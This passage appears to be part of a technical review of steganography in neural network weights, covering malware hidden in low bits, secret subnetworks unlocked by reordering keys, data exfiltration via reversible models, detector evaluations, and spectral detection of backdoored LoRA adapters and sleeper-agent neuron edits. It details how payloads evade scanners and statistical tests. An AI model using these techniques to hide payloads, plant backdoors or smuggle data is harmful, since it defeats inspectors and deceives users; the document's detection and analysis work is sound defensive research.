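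Using SqueezeNet as the carrier also raises doubts about this test. Low-bit storage had reduced its accuracy to below 1% with payloads of 0.36 megabytes or more, so at least the largest of the six samples, Kovter (0.41 megabytes), would have made the model useless. The paper also reports a clean scan for Kovter hidden in SqueezeNet's signs, although it gives their capacity as 0.15 megabytes.

Wang and colleagues scanned a random selection of their models on VirusTotal, and none of its 58 engines flagged any of them. They had expected this, because the malware was no longer in one piece. VirusTotal identified the files as zip archives, the container format that PyTorch uses.

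Wang and colleagues found signs of hidden malware by comparing the bytes in each layer of a MobileNet model with a known malware sample. One layer matched far better than the others. An antivirus company could do the same with its collection of known malware, at least for payloads that the sender hasn't encrypted. The comparison would not have worked on the low-bit payloads of Song and colleagues, which were encrypted. Wood and Stringer ran no antivirus scan, but argue that no existing scanner could read a payload from the order of the rows. Statistical tests designed for weights pose a greater risk of detection than antivirus scanners do.

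The evidence that hiding a payload does no harm is also narrow. Most of it comes from measuring the accuracy of image classifiers with 32-bit weights on a single standard test. The researchers knew where the payload was and could adjust its size until accuracy stayed high. A payload might not change accuracy on that test but still affect how the model handles unusual inputs. The 2026 experiments on language models used current formats and larger carriers, but they compared predictions on ordinary sentences and did not test whether the models became worse at long tasks such as programming, where small differences can add up.

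## Experiments that hid a working network inside another

Unlike the inert payloads described so far, a hidden subnetwork can perform its own task. Since 2020, researchers have built image classifiers that perform a different task when a secret key rearranges their weights, and others that reproduce their training images when run in reverse. Such networks are hard to detect because ordinary models also contain accurate hidden networks that nobody put there.

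### One set of weights, two tasks

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes a hypothetical spy at a technology company who wants to smuggle out one of its secret models. The spy trains a harmless model that the company is willing to publish, and an accomplice with the key turns the published model into the secret one. Ordinary steganography would be clumsy. The researchers calculated that hiding the 25.6 million weights of ResNet-50 in pictures would take about 4 billion pixels with a method then current.

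Their own method treats the weights of each layer as a long list. In their normal order, the weights perform the public task. The key determines a new order for every list, and the weights in that order form the second network, which has the same layers and the same numbers but connects them differently. Both networks learn at once. The computer measures each network's loss (a score for how wrong its answers are) on its own task, adds the two, and adjusts the shared weights to reduce the total:

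total loss = loss of the weights as they stand on the public task + loss of the reordered weights on the secret task

Wood and Stringer also used reordering, but they compensated for every move so that the model still computed the same thing. Guo and colleagues scrambled individual weights without compensating, so the reordered network computes something different, or nothing useful if the key is wrong.

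They tried this with four standard image collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (the same in 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). A ResNet-50 trained only on CIFAR-10 classified 94.45% of test images correctly. One that shared its weights with a CIFAR-100 network scored 94.33%, and the CIFAR-100 network scored 75.15%, against 75.14% when trained alone. Even with all four tasks in one set of weights, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93.83%. The researchers also packed ten networks for the same task into one set of weights, which lowered each network's accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more accuracy, which fits their explanation that large networks have spare capacity.

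An inspector therefore can't expect poor performance on the public task to reveal the hidden network, but other signs might. Many image networks, including this ResNet-50, store averages of their internal values. Each hidden network needs its own set, so an extra set in the file would be suspicious. Guo and colleagues also trained a version without this giveaway, and it scored 93.35% on CIFAR-10 alone and 92.84% when paired with CIFAR-100. The number of outputs also limits what can be hidden. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 10 outputs has no room for a hidden network that needs 100, so in that pair the CIFAR-100 classifier would have to be the public one.

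Besides the model, the receiver needs only a key of a few hundred bits, from which to generate the new order of the weights. Guo and colleagues suggest that even a password would do. Sending the order itself would take far more data. A single ResNet-50 layer with 36,864 weights has about 10^152,336 possible orders, so specifying one takes some 506,000 bits. Liu and colleagues' sign method had the same problem with its list of positions. Because the key is so short, the hidden network really is in the weights rather than in the extra information the receiver gets.

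### What the hardness theorem proves

Guo and colleagues assume a well-informed inspector, such as a security team that knows which secrets the company wants to keep. This inspector knows the hiding method, has all the weights, suspects a particular secret task and has labelled examples of it. Only the key is missing. The obvious test is to look for a reordering that does well on the suspected task, and the researchers state it as a yes-or-no problem called EXISTS-PERM (short for "exists permutation"):

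Given a network h, labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), a loss ℓ and a threshold L, is there a reordering π of the weights such that

(1/n) × [ℓ(h_π(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h_π(xₙ), yₙ)] < L ?

Here h_π is the network with its weights in the new order. The question is whether any reordering brings the average loss on the suspected task below the threshold.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed reordering is therefore easy to check, because the inspector can run the reordered network on the examples and compute the loss. NP-completeness also means that a fast method for every case of EXISTS-PERM would yield a fast method for every other problem whose answers are easy to check. These include thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

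The proof of one version of the theorem starts from a logic puzzle. The puzzle has variables and a list of clauses, each containing three statements, and the aim is to set each variable to true or false so that exactly one statement in every clause is true. Guo and colleagues turn the puzzle into a tiny model that multiplies each input by +1 or −1 and adds the results. The multiplier at each position represents one variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false.

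Each clause becomes one data point. For the clause "a, b, or not c", the data point has 1 in the places of a and b, −1 in the place of c and 0 everywhere else. If a and c are true and b is false, the model's output is

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −1

and exactly one of the three statements holds. Any assignment that makes none, two or three of them true gives −3, 1 or 3 instead. The correct answer for every data point is set at −1, and the threshold is low enough that a single wrong clause breaks it. A reordering that passes the test is then a solution to the puzzle, provided the model has the right number of +1s, and one can simply try every number. So a fast method for finding reorderings would also solve the puzzles.

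This result concerns the worst case. It gives inspectors reason not to expect a fast method that works for every network and set of examples, but the hard cases may all be logic puzzles encoded as networks. The model in the proof is a row of +1s and −1s with specially constructed data, which is very different from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Many problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. One is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which programs have solved, with proof, for tens of thousands of stops.

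Guo and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they claim in their abstract to have proved that detecting the secret network is "computationally infeasible". (Their conclusion adds the qualifier "in its general form".) To justify the stronger claim, they would have to show that detection is nearly always hard for the networks a sender actually produces by training with a randomly chosen key. Cryptographers require this kind of hardness of a good cipher, and later papers prove it for certain backdoors under cryptographic assumptions.

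The theorem also covers only inspectors who search for the reordering. An inspector might instead notice a spare set of stored averages or some statistical oddity. Even a search for the reordering only has to cover those that a key can produce. A random 256-bit key leaves about 10^77 possibilities, which is far too many to try. But a password that a person can remember may be guessable, and an inspector who has examples of the secret task can check each guess by running the model.

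### Innocent models that fail the test

Even if an inspector could solve EXISTS-PERM, the answer might not reveal whether anyone had hidden a network. Guo and colleagues trained one network only on CIFAR-100 and another only on CIFAR-10. They then used a program to rearrange the CIFAR-100 network's weights, layer by layer and without changing any values, to match the CIFAR-10 network's weights as closely as possible. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, although nobody had hidden a network in it.

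They did the same for five other pairs of tasks. The table compares these innocent networks with networks trained to do both tasks. All of them use the version of ResNet-50 without stored averages.

| Suspected hidden task | Public task | Clean network, reordered | Planted network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 92.84% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.46% | 93.09% | 1.6 |
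| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 89.51% | 92.48% | 3.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 97.39% | 2.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.02% | 97.45% | 4.4 |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 93.45% | 96.95% | 3.5 |

An inspector who flagged every model that some reordering made 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 would have flagged two of the three clean ones. To avoid this, the threshold has to fall in the narrow gap between the innocent and the planted networks. (In the text of the paper, the planted CIFAR-10 network in the first row has an error of 8.16%, but the paper's own table gives an accuracy of 92.84%, which makes the error 7.16%.)

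Even this gap may not be reliable. The matching program only imitated another network's weights, and a search that tried to improve accuracy directly might find better reorderings. In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) trained whole networks just by reordering their random starting weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their small network had an error of about 0.24%, slightly lower than with two standard training methods.

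Their work also suggests why matching succeeds. In several trained image networks, they sorted the weights leading into each neuron in a layer and found that the sorted lists were almost identical from neuron to neuron. Much of what each network had learned was therefore in the order of its weights. If two trained networks contain roughly the same set of weights, reordering can turn one into a reasonably close copy of the other.

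But this doesn't prove that a better search would close the gap. Qiu and Suda got their best results from fresh random weights. When they started from the shuffled weights of a trained network, which is closer to the inspector's situation, accuracy stopped improving about halfway through training.

### Accurate subnetworks in random weights

Selecting weights, rather than reordering them, can also produce a working network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched untrained networks for a subset of weights that could perform a useful task with the rest switched off. Their algorithm gave each weight a score and kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training adjusted the scores but left the weights unchanged.

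In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contained a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of the images correctly using 30% of the weights. A normally trained ResNet-34 had the same accuracy and slightly more weights (21.8 million against 20.6 million). The random weights all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from the more usual bell-curve distribution, the best subnetwork reached 67.95%.

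They explain by counting why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the tiny chance that any one subnetwork happens to be good enough, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is good enough is then roughly

(1 − q)^S

Adding one weight doubles the number of possible subsets, so S soon grows large enough to make up for a very small q. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, but they aren't, because they share weights. Ramanujan and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition about extremely wide networks, but their experiments suggest that real networks are wide enough for the effect to matter.

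The classifier owes its accuracy to the search, not to anything hidden in the random numbers when they were generated. Recording which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, and recording an arbitrary reordering of a network that size would take even more. With so many options, it isn't surprising that a search can find a good one. The matching experiment is similar, because the program had a trained CIFAR-10 network to copy.

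A short, 256-bit key can select only 10^77 of the 10^152,336 possible reorderings of one ResNet-50 layer, so it is unlikely to turn a traffic-sign classifier into an accurate face recogniser by luck. If a key does this, someone almost certainly trained the weights to fit it.

This argument has two weak points. It works only if the rule that turns keys into reorderings was fixed in advance, because otherwise someone could search for a good reordering and then write a rule that produces it. It also requires good reorderings to be so rare that 10^77 random tries would be unlikely to hit one, and nobody seems to have measured how rare they are. Guo and colleagues did find that without the right key their models performed no better on the secret task than random networks, as one would expect if good reorderings were rare.

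So an accurate subnetwork is almost no evidence that someone hid one. A planted network is one that somebody put there intentionally and can retrieve with a short key. An inspector with only the weights may be unable to establish either fact, and would learn more from finding a working key or the training code. Even a working key wouldn't prove bad intentions, because, as Guo and colleagues suggest, a company could plant a network in its own model as a watermark and later reveal the key to prove ownership.

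### Three tests of a hidden pair

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network*, hid two networks in a carrier network that removes noise from photographs. One hidden network hides a picture inside another picture, and the other recovers it. The system, called PUSNet, is meant to let two people who want to communicate secretly download their tools from a public site without attracting attention. Some of the carrier's weights are missing, and the key generates numbers to fill the gaps rather than reordering the weights. Each hidden network has its own key.

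Nearly all existing steganalysis tools were for pictures, video and text, so Li and colleagues devised their own tests for the model. They compared the carrier with clean networks of the same design that they had trained only to remove noise.

The carrier did its public job slightly worse than a clean network. It scored 0.70 to 0.78 decibels lower on a standard measure of image quality, on which the clean network scored about 33 to 34. Li and colleagues call this loss negligible, and it is hard to see by eye. But it appeared in all three photo collections they used, so an inspector who knew exactly how well the model should perform might notice it. Someone who found the model on a public site would not know what score to expect.

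They also compared the overall distribution of the weights and found that the carrier was no further from either of two clean networks than those two were from each other. The clean networks differed in only one training setting, which shows how much clean models can vary. The measure ignores where each weight is in the network, so it could miss a pattern that depends on position.

In a final experiment, none of 1,000 random keys activated a usable hidden network. The resulting pictures scored below 9 decibels, so they bore little resemblance to the correct ones. This shows that the keys are hard to guess, but the experiment didn't test whether the carrier is hard to detect.

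The three tests are weak evidence of secrecy. The distribution test involved one carrier and two clean networks, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and nobody trained a detector on many examples of each. The people who designed the hiding method also chose the tests. Asking an independent team to identify the carriers in a large set of carrier and clean networks would be more informative.

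### Networks that run backwards

Guo and colleagues' hidden networks must take the same kind of input and give the same kind of output as the carrier. A carrier that turns a photograph into a label can therefore hide another classifier but can't return stored photographs. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, avoided this limit by training classifiers that also work in reverse, from output to input. The same model labels pictures when run forwards and produces pictures from its training data when run backwards. This could help an insider who is allowed to export models but not data to take the data out.

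One small network memorised all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Another, which appeared to recognise attributes such as hats and glasses, memorised about 21,000 photographs of 800 people. The quality of the recovered images fell as a network memorised more of them. A new model trained on the recovered faces was nearly as accurate as one trained on the originals (64.3% against 65.6%), but the difference was much larger with 4,096 recovered CIFAR-10 photographs (61.2% against 78.5%).

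These pictures are stored data, but they are far less fragile than data in the low bits. Amit and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights, at a level too low to hurt the classifier, wiped out low-bit payloads but hardly affected the memorised pictures. The pictures are part of what the network has learned to compute, so they are much harder to remove without damaging the classifier.

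Pictures memorised by a model that can be run backwards are easier to detect than a network hidden by a secret reordering, because an inspector who knows the method can also run the model backwards. Amit and colleagues' detector searches for an input that makes the reversed model produce something close to the average picture in the dataset. Such an input is easy to find if the model has memorised pictures and very hard to find otherwise. The inspector needs the dataset, but doesn't need to know which pictures the model has memorised or how the thief planned to retrieve them.

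Twenty trials tested the detector on clean and infected versions of five models. The measure was AUC, the probability that the detector rates an infected model as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 1.0 on four of the models and 0.95 on the fifth, a simple digit classifier.

This is the best detection result in any of these studies, but Amit and colleagues acknowledge that the detector assumes the model has memorised many pictures, and that inspectors would need software that can reverse any model they receive. Twenty trials are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if all 20 were independent and none produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Because the detector looks for memorised pictures, it might also miss a reversed network that does some other job.

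### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Each of these hidden networks performs a whole task of its own and is trained together with its carrier. A backdoor can be much smaller, because it only has to redirect abilities the carrier already has. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable AI agent, and that frontier agents can spot such edits.

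A reference copy is therefore likely to be more useful against this kind of backdoor than against a hidden network. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). An inspector can look for that pattern by comparing the model's weights with the reference copy's. Training a hidden network into an existing model would probably also change weights throughout it, so the changes might look like those from ordinary fine-tuning. Backdoors created by training may also spread across many weights, which makes them harder to find than a handful of edited neurons.

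## Statistical tests for hidden data

A reference copy also gives an inspector the best chance of finding stored data. The inspector subtracts one file from the other, weight by weight. If the publisher claims to have changed only the number format, the inspector can repeat the conversion on the reference copy, and every weight should match.

A difference from the original weights doesn't prove that a model contains hidden data, because most published models have had further training, which also changes weights. But overwriting the lowest 8 of the 23 fraction bits in an FP32 weight changes it by at most about 0.003%, while fine-tuning has no such limit. A file in which nearly every weight has changed, but none by more than about 0.003%, is therefore very suspicious. If the model has also been fine-tuned, this limit no longer applies, and subtracting the original weights can't separate the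 changes made by hiding data from those made by fine-tuning.

Data stored in the order of the rows is easy to notice when the file is compared with the original, but a reordered file doesn't necessarily contain a payload. Wood and Stringer also recommend random reordering to sanitise files, so a cautious user may have reordered it.

### Why the low bits give so little away

Without a reference copy, the inspector has to know what clean weights look like. The table shows the last eight fraction bits of six invented FP32 weights in four situations.

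| Weight | Clean, trained in FP32 | Carrying the word "secret" | Carrying the same word, encrypted | Clean, converted from BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0213 | 01010110 | 01110011 | 11000111 | 00000000 |
| −0.0078 | 00100100 | 01100101 | 01111000 | 00000000 |
| 0.0341 | 01110001 | 01100011 | 10000101 | 00000000 |
| −0.0127 | 10101001 | 01110010 | 00101001 | 00000000 |
| 0.0052 | 11000011 | 01100101 | 11100111 | 00000000 |
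| −0.0269 | 01100100 | 01110100 | 10011101 | 00000000 |

The unencrypted word is easy to notice because every group of bits starts with 011, as all lower-case letters do in ASCII. Encryption removes this pattern and leaves bits that look random.

The last eight bits of clean FP32 weights look random for a different reason. Small weights are more common than large ones, but these bits cover such a narrow range of values that the distribution is nearly flat across it, so every combination appears about equally often. Higher bits are less uniform. The highest fraction bit of a clean weight is 0 somewhat more often than 1, so random data written there disturbs the statistics.

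Clean weights don't always look random. If someone trained a model in BF16 and saved it in FP32, the last 16 bits of every weight are zero, and any payload there would be obvious without a statistical test.

### Detectors trained on examples

Nobody has a collection of real carriers to learn from, so researchers make their own. They gather clean models and hide data in a copy of each. For every model, they compute features that might differ between the clean and altered versions, such as the spread of the weights or how often a given bit is 1. They train a classifier on labelled examples to recognize which features go with hidden data, then run it on models it hasn't seen and count its mistakes.

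Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias*, argued that the hiding methods known at the time inevitably bias the statistics of the weights. They reported that their classifiers could detect even small payloads.

In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) used four large collections of image classifiers with only about 2,000 weights each. They overwrote the lowest bits of every weight with a malware sample, repeated or cut short to fit. They tried every number of bits from 1 to 23 and trained separate detectors for each.

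The tests used three kinds of features. The first was the weights themselves. The second was the model's gradients on a blank input, which are the adjustments that training on that input would make. The third was the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild typical models from a collection. This error should be larger for an altered model.

The plain weights worked best. With 19 or more bits overwritten, the best classifier was right at least 99% of the time in all four collections. With 18 bits, its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 17% of clean models in the worst collection. With 16 bits, its accuracy was below 50% in all four.

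Guessing would score 50%, so a classifier that does much worse needs explaining. With 8 bits overwritten, accuracy was only 12% to 15%. The likely cause is the way Gilkarov and Dubin divided their data. Each altered model had an almost identical clean twin, and 80% of all models went into the training set. The classifier had therefore usually seen a test model's twin, with the opposite label, and copied that label. If it did this whenever it knew the twin and guessed otherwise, its accuracy would be

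0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

and several of their classifiers scored almost exactly that. So these low figures don't measure how well the payloads were hidden.

The high figures also need some caution, because Gilkarov and Dubin wrote the same string into the same positions of every altered model in a collection. A classifier could do well by learning to recognise that string, which an inspector wouldn't normally know in advance.

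The paper also tests a method that needs no examples of hidden data, which has the advantage of not being tied to one way of hiding it. The method flags a model if the autoencoder's error is above a threshold set from clean models. With all 23 bits overwritten, it classified 80% to 89% of the models correctly. But roughly 77% of the test models were altered, so flagging every model would have been nearly as accurate. The published precision and recall (whose column labels seem to have been swapped) imply that the method wrongly flagged about half the clean models in three collections and over 80% in the fourth.

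### Six training models instead of 40,000

In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) built their next detector using only six example models: three clean ones and an altered copy of each. They put their earlier method's requirement at about 40,000.

One detection method turns each model into a greyscale picture. Each of the four bytes in a 32-bit weight becomes a pixel with a brightness from 0 to 255. The first bytes of all the weights form one square, the second bytes another, and so on. The method joins the four squares and shrinks the result to 100 or 256 pixels on each side. A neural network then learns to map the pictures to points, with clean models close together and altered ones far from them. The detector classifies a new model by whether its point is nearer to those of the clean training models or the altered ones.

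The table shows the accuracy of both detectors. The results in the 2023 column are for plain weights used as features, and the two columns for well-known designs show the accuracy of the better of the two networks that Gilkarov and Dubin tried.

| Fraction bits overwritten in every weight | 2023 detector, four collections of small classifiers | *Model X-Ray*, one of these collections | *Model X-Ray*, five well-known designs with up to 10 million weights | *Model X-Ray*, 14 well-known designs with 10 to 100 million weights |
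|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 86–100% | 85–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | 39–93% | 85–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 16–47% | 85–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 12–15% | 85–100% | 100% | 70% or more |
| 6 | 12–15% | – | 100% | 70% or more |
| 2 | 12–15% | – | 55–65% | – |

*Model X-Ray* is a real advance because it detects payloads that do not visibly harm the carrier model. Overwriting 16 bits hardly affected any of the well-known designs, while overwriting 20 bits cut MobileNet's accuracy from 70% to 34% and overwriting 22 bits cut ResNet-50's from 74% to 11%. An inspector can reject models this badly damaged without a statistical test.

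The abstract also mentions success "in some cases" when a payload takes up only 6% of each weight, or two bits out of 32. The detector's accuracy at that size was 55% to 65%, not much better than chance.

Each figure in the table comes from a detector trained and tested on the same number of overwritten bits, a number an inspector wouldn't know. Gilkarov and Dubin therefore also computed a combined score for clean models and all 23 amounts of overwriting, giving more weight to the harder cases. The best typical score was about 85%. Clean models count for half of the score, so a detector that scored 85% could wrongly flag up to 30% of them.

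The test sets were also very small, with five clean models in one and 14 in the other. The 50 repeated training runs show that the results don't depend on a lucky start, but they all used the same clean test models. Even if the detector correctly clears all five, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 45%. With 14, the limit is 19%.

If clean low bits look random, it is surprising that a detector can find 6 or 8 overwritten bits. The reason may be that the payloads were malware files, which tend to contain long runs of zeros and repeated sequences, and that Gilkarov and Dubin repeated them to fill the whole model. Neither of their papers describes encrypting the malware first. A properly encrypted payload would have none of these patterns, so the published results don't show that *Model X-Ray* would detect one. A simple way to check would be to test it on carriers filled with random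 bits.

### Making a reference copy from the suspect

A fine-tuned copy of the suspect model can also stand in for a missing reference copy. *Calibration-based Steganalysis for Neural Network Steganography* (2023) uses this method. Fine-tuning damages many payloads, as Liu and colleagues found with AlexNet, but it should change the statistics of a clean model very little. A large change would therefore suggest that the original contained a payload.

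The method computes statistical moments of the weights, such as the mean and variance, before and after fine-tuning. A logistic regression uses both sets of moments to learn to tell clean models from those carrying hidden data. A sender may have constrained the original training to make the weights fit a payload. The fine-tuning omits any such constraint, so the weights can drift back towards ordinary values.

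*Calibration-based Steganalysis for Neural Network Steganography* reports better detection than earlier methods when the payload is small relative to the model. It also describes existing detectors as poor at finding such payloads, which appears to conflict with Yin and colleagues' claim that their detector still worked on them.

Calibration seems to work best against hiding methods that change the weights noticeably. If a payload changes each weight by a few billionths, the mean and variance will barely change, so it will be hard to detect from them even with a reference. The inspector also needs suitable training data and enough computing power to train the suspect model. This is easy for an image classifier, but fine-tuning a language model with trillions of weights just to inspect it would be expensive.

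### Ownership watermarks

Finding hidden data doesn't establish that anyone meant harm, because some developers hide data in their own models to prove ownership. *Steganalysis of Neural Networks Based on Symmetric Histogram Distribution* (2023) describes the first method for writing such a watermark into the weights. The method adds a term to the training objective that pulls the weights towards values from which the owner can later read a string of bits. A more recent method stores up to 6,000 bits in a similar way, for several receivers. The two methods lowered the accuracy of the models carrying the data by 1.47% and 0.22%, respectively.

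Song and colleagues stored photographs in much the same way, and a plot of the weights showed the change in their distribution. A watermark that works this way can shift the distribution too. A detector that responds to the shift has found hidden data, but it can't distinguish a watermark from stolen patient records. The inspector would have to ask the publisher, who could produce the key and show the decoded data.

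*Steganalysis of Neural Networks Based on Symmetric Histogram Distribution* also proposes a detector for data hidden during training, and this one doesn't use the weights. It runs images through the suspect network and collects the probabilities the network assigns to each label. A classifier trained on the outputs of clean networks and networks with hidden data then decides which group the suspect network resembles. This could help an inspector who can't access the weights, but it can't detect a payload that leaves the outputs unchanged.

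### Hidden orderings and secret keys

All these detectors need some difference between clean models and carriers. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure it. Let P(x) be the probability that a clean model has the form x, and Q(x) the probability that a carrier does. Cachin's measure is the divergence between the two:

D = the sum, over every possible x, of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

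If D is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test can do better than guessing. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

Suppose that a particular bit is 1 in 50% of clean weights and 60% of altered ones. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.029

for each weight. One weight tells the inspector almost nothing. But if the weights are independent their divergences add up, and 1,000 of them give a total of about 29. A clean model then has around 500 ones and an altered model around 600, so an inspector who sets the threshold at 550 will misjudge fewer than one model in 1,000 of either kind. Slight biases are therefore dangerous for a sender who uses many weights.

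Nobody knows P for trained networks, so researchers have to estimate it from examples. Li and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale when they compared their carrier with two clean networks. They used a different measure, the earth mover's distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.

P is easier to guess for the order of rows. Wood and Stringer know of no reason for training to favour one order over another, so they assume all orders are equally likely in a clean model. They also assume the inspector has no reference copy. Their receiver derives a canonical order from the rows themselves using a fixed rule, such as sorting. The message is the position of the actual order in a list of all possible orders.

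If the rule is public, an inspector can use it to read the message. Encrypting the message prevents this but still leaves a trace, because a two-bit message uses only four of the six possible orders of three rows. A clean model has one of the other two orders a third of the time, but a carrier never does. An inspector who finds either of those two orders can therefore be certain that this method hid nothing there. In Cachin's formula, Q is zero for some orders that P allows, so D is infinite, which is why Wood and Stringer call the system perfectly insecure.

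A "perfectly insecure" hiding method can still be hard to detect without false alarms. An inspector who rejected every model without a spare order would stop all the carriers, but would also reject two-thirds of the clean models in the three-row example, and more than half with any larger number of rows. Evidence from many layers would help if the payload filled them all. If each layer of a clean 32-layer model had the same two-thirds chance of lacking a spare order, all 32 would lack one only about once in 430,000 times.

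This test fails if the rule for the canonical order depends on a secret key, because the inspector can't compute the starting order and so learns nothing from the actual order. Wood and Stringer conclude that this makes the system perfectly secure.

Wood and Stringer's claim that D is zero is slightly too strong. Cachin's measure assumes an inspector with unlimited computing power, who could try every key until a readable file appeared. A short key and an ordinary file can also produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so D isn't exactly zero. But no actual inspector could try that many keys, so the claim holds in practice, provided that clean orders really are random.

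Reordering also slightly changes the rounding errors, and they suspect that a model works best in the order it had during training. If so, an inspector might notice that a suspect model performs slightly worse than it could. They didn't test this, and they advise defenders to rely on sanitisation instead.

### Methods, formats and sizes outside the training set

A useful detector has to work on models unlike its training examples. In 2023, Gilkarov and Dubin tried to build a single detector for every kind of model, had little success, and built a separate one for each network design instead. *Model X-Ray* did better with a detector trained on three small designs, which was at least 70% accurate on much larger ones when six or more bits were overwritten. However, all these models were image classifiers of broadly the same type, and two of the five small test designs were relatives of MobileNets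 in the training set.

The evidence that detectors transfer to other hiding methods is weaker. Gilkarov and Dubin tested *Model X-Ray* on three clean models and 13 carrying payloads hidden by MaleficNet, which spreads each bit of a payload over many weights by changing each one slightly. From many trained detectors, they selected those at least 60% accurate on both groups and listed six, the best of which scored 80%. Flagging all 16 models would have been right 81% of the time, and Gilkarov and Dubin estimate that informed guessing would score between 66% and 87.5%, depending on the network. The 80% is more impressive if it gives equal weight to clean models and carriers, but it would still be the best of many attempts on only three clean models.

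*MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the only report that covers language models, found that defences designed for other networks were weak against payloads hidden in four open models.

Another gap is that both of Gilkarov and Dubin's detectors were tested only on FP32 weights, and *Model X-Ray* builds its picture from the four bytes of a 32-bit number. The researchers suggest using only the last byte for 16-bit models, but leave this and the shorter quantised formats to future work. BF16 has less room for a payload, but a detector trained on FP32 might still miss one there.

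The models in circulation are also far larger than any in these tests. Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many weights as the largest network that *Model X-Ray* examined. Because the picture stays the same size, each pixel has to represent more bytes as the model grows. In the larger picture, each pixel represents about 6,000 bytes for a network with 100 million weights, and more than 400,000 for an FP32 language model with 7 billion weights.

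The experiments also filled every weight in the carrier, though the 2023 paper acknowledges that real attackers might not. A 1-megabyte program stored at one byte per weight would change only one in 7,000 of the language model's weights. If those weights were consecutive, the program would faintly affect a strip of about 128 of the picture's 65,536 pixels and supply roughly 2% of the bytes used to compute each one.

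## Finding backdoors from the weights alone

A backdoor, unlike stored data, needs weights that make the model respond to a trigger, and those weights are in the file even if the trigger never appears. An inspector who only runs the model will probably miss the backdoor, because they are unlikely to type an unknown trigger by chance. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of backdoors in the weights, usually by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its reference copy.

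### Why a backdoor may leave a compact mark

Much of this work concerns low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix. LoRA leaves the matrix as it is and learns a separate change, ΔW, as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = B × A

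A matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns has 9 million entries. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 3,000 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, so together they contain 96,000 numbers. People share adapters as small files on sites such as Hugging Face, and users add them to their own copies of the base model, often after little more than a quick check that they work.

Any ΔW is a sum of simple parts, which a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition can find:

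ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much the input resembles a pattern v and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. The singular value σ is the part's strength. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of ΔW (the sum of its squared entries).

Suppose a change has two singular values, 3 and 0.1. The first part then accounts for 9 / 9.01, or 99.9%, of the squared size, so nearly the whole change lies in one direction. If the singular values are instead 1.5 and 1.4, the first part accounts for only 2.25 / 4.21, or 53%.

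A backdoor is a simple rule (when the trigger appears, give this response), so a single strong part might be enough to carry it. Teaching a model to program or to follow instructions affects how it handles many inputs, and probably takes several parts of similar strength. If so, a backdoored adapter should look more like the first example than the second. This is only a hypothesis. Training on a narrow but harmless task could also concentrate the change in one part, and training a backdoor might spread it over several.

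### A perfect score on backdoored adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested the idea on adapters for three small language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. In these models, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on the others. Each attention layer has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output. The detector computes five statistics for the adapter's change to each matrix.

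| Statistic | What it measures | Singular values 3 and 0.1 | Singular values 1.5 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Strength of the strongest part | 3 | 1.5 |
| Overall size | Square root of the squared size | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Concentration | Largest singular value divided by the sum of them all | 97% | 52% |
| Entropy | How evenly the strength is spread over the parts | 0.14 | 0.69 |
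| Kurtosis | Whether a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

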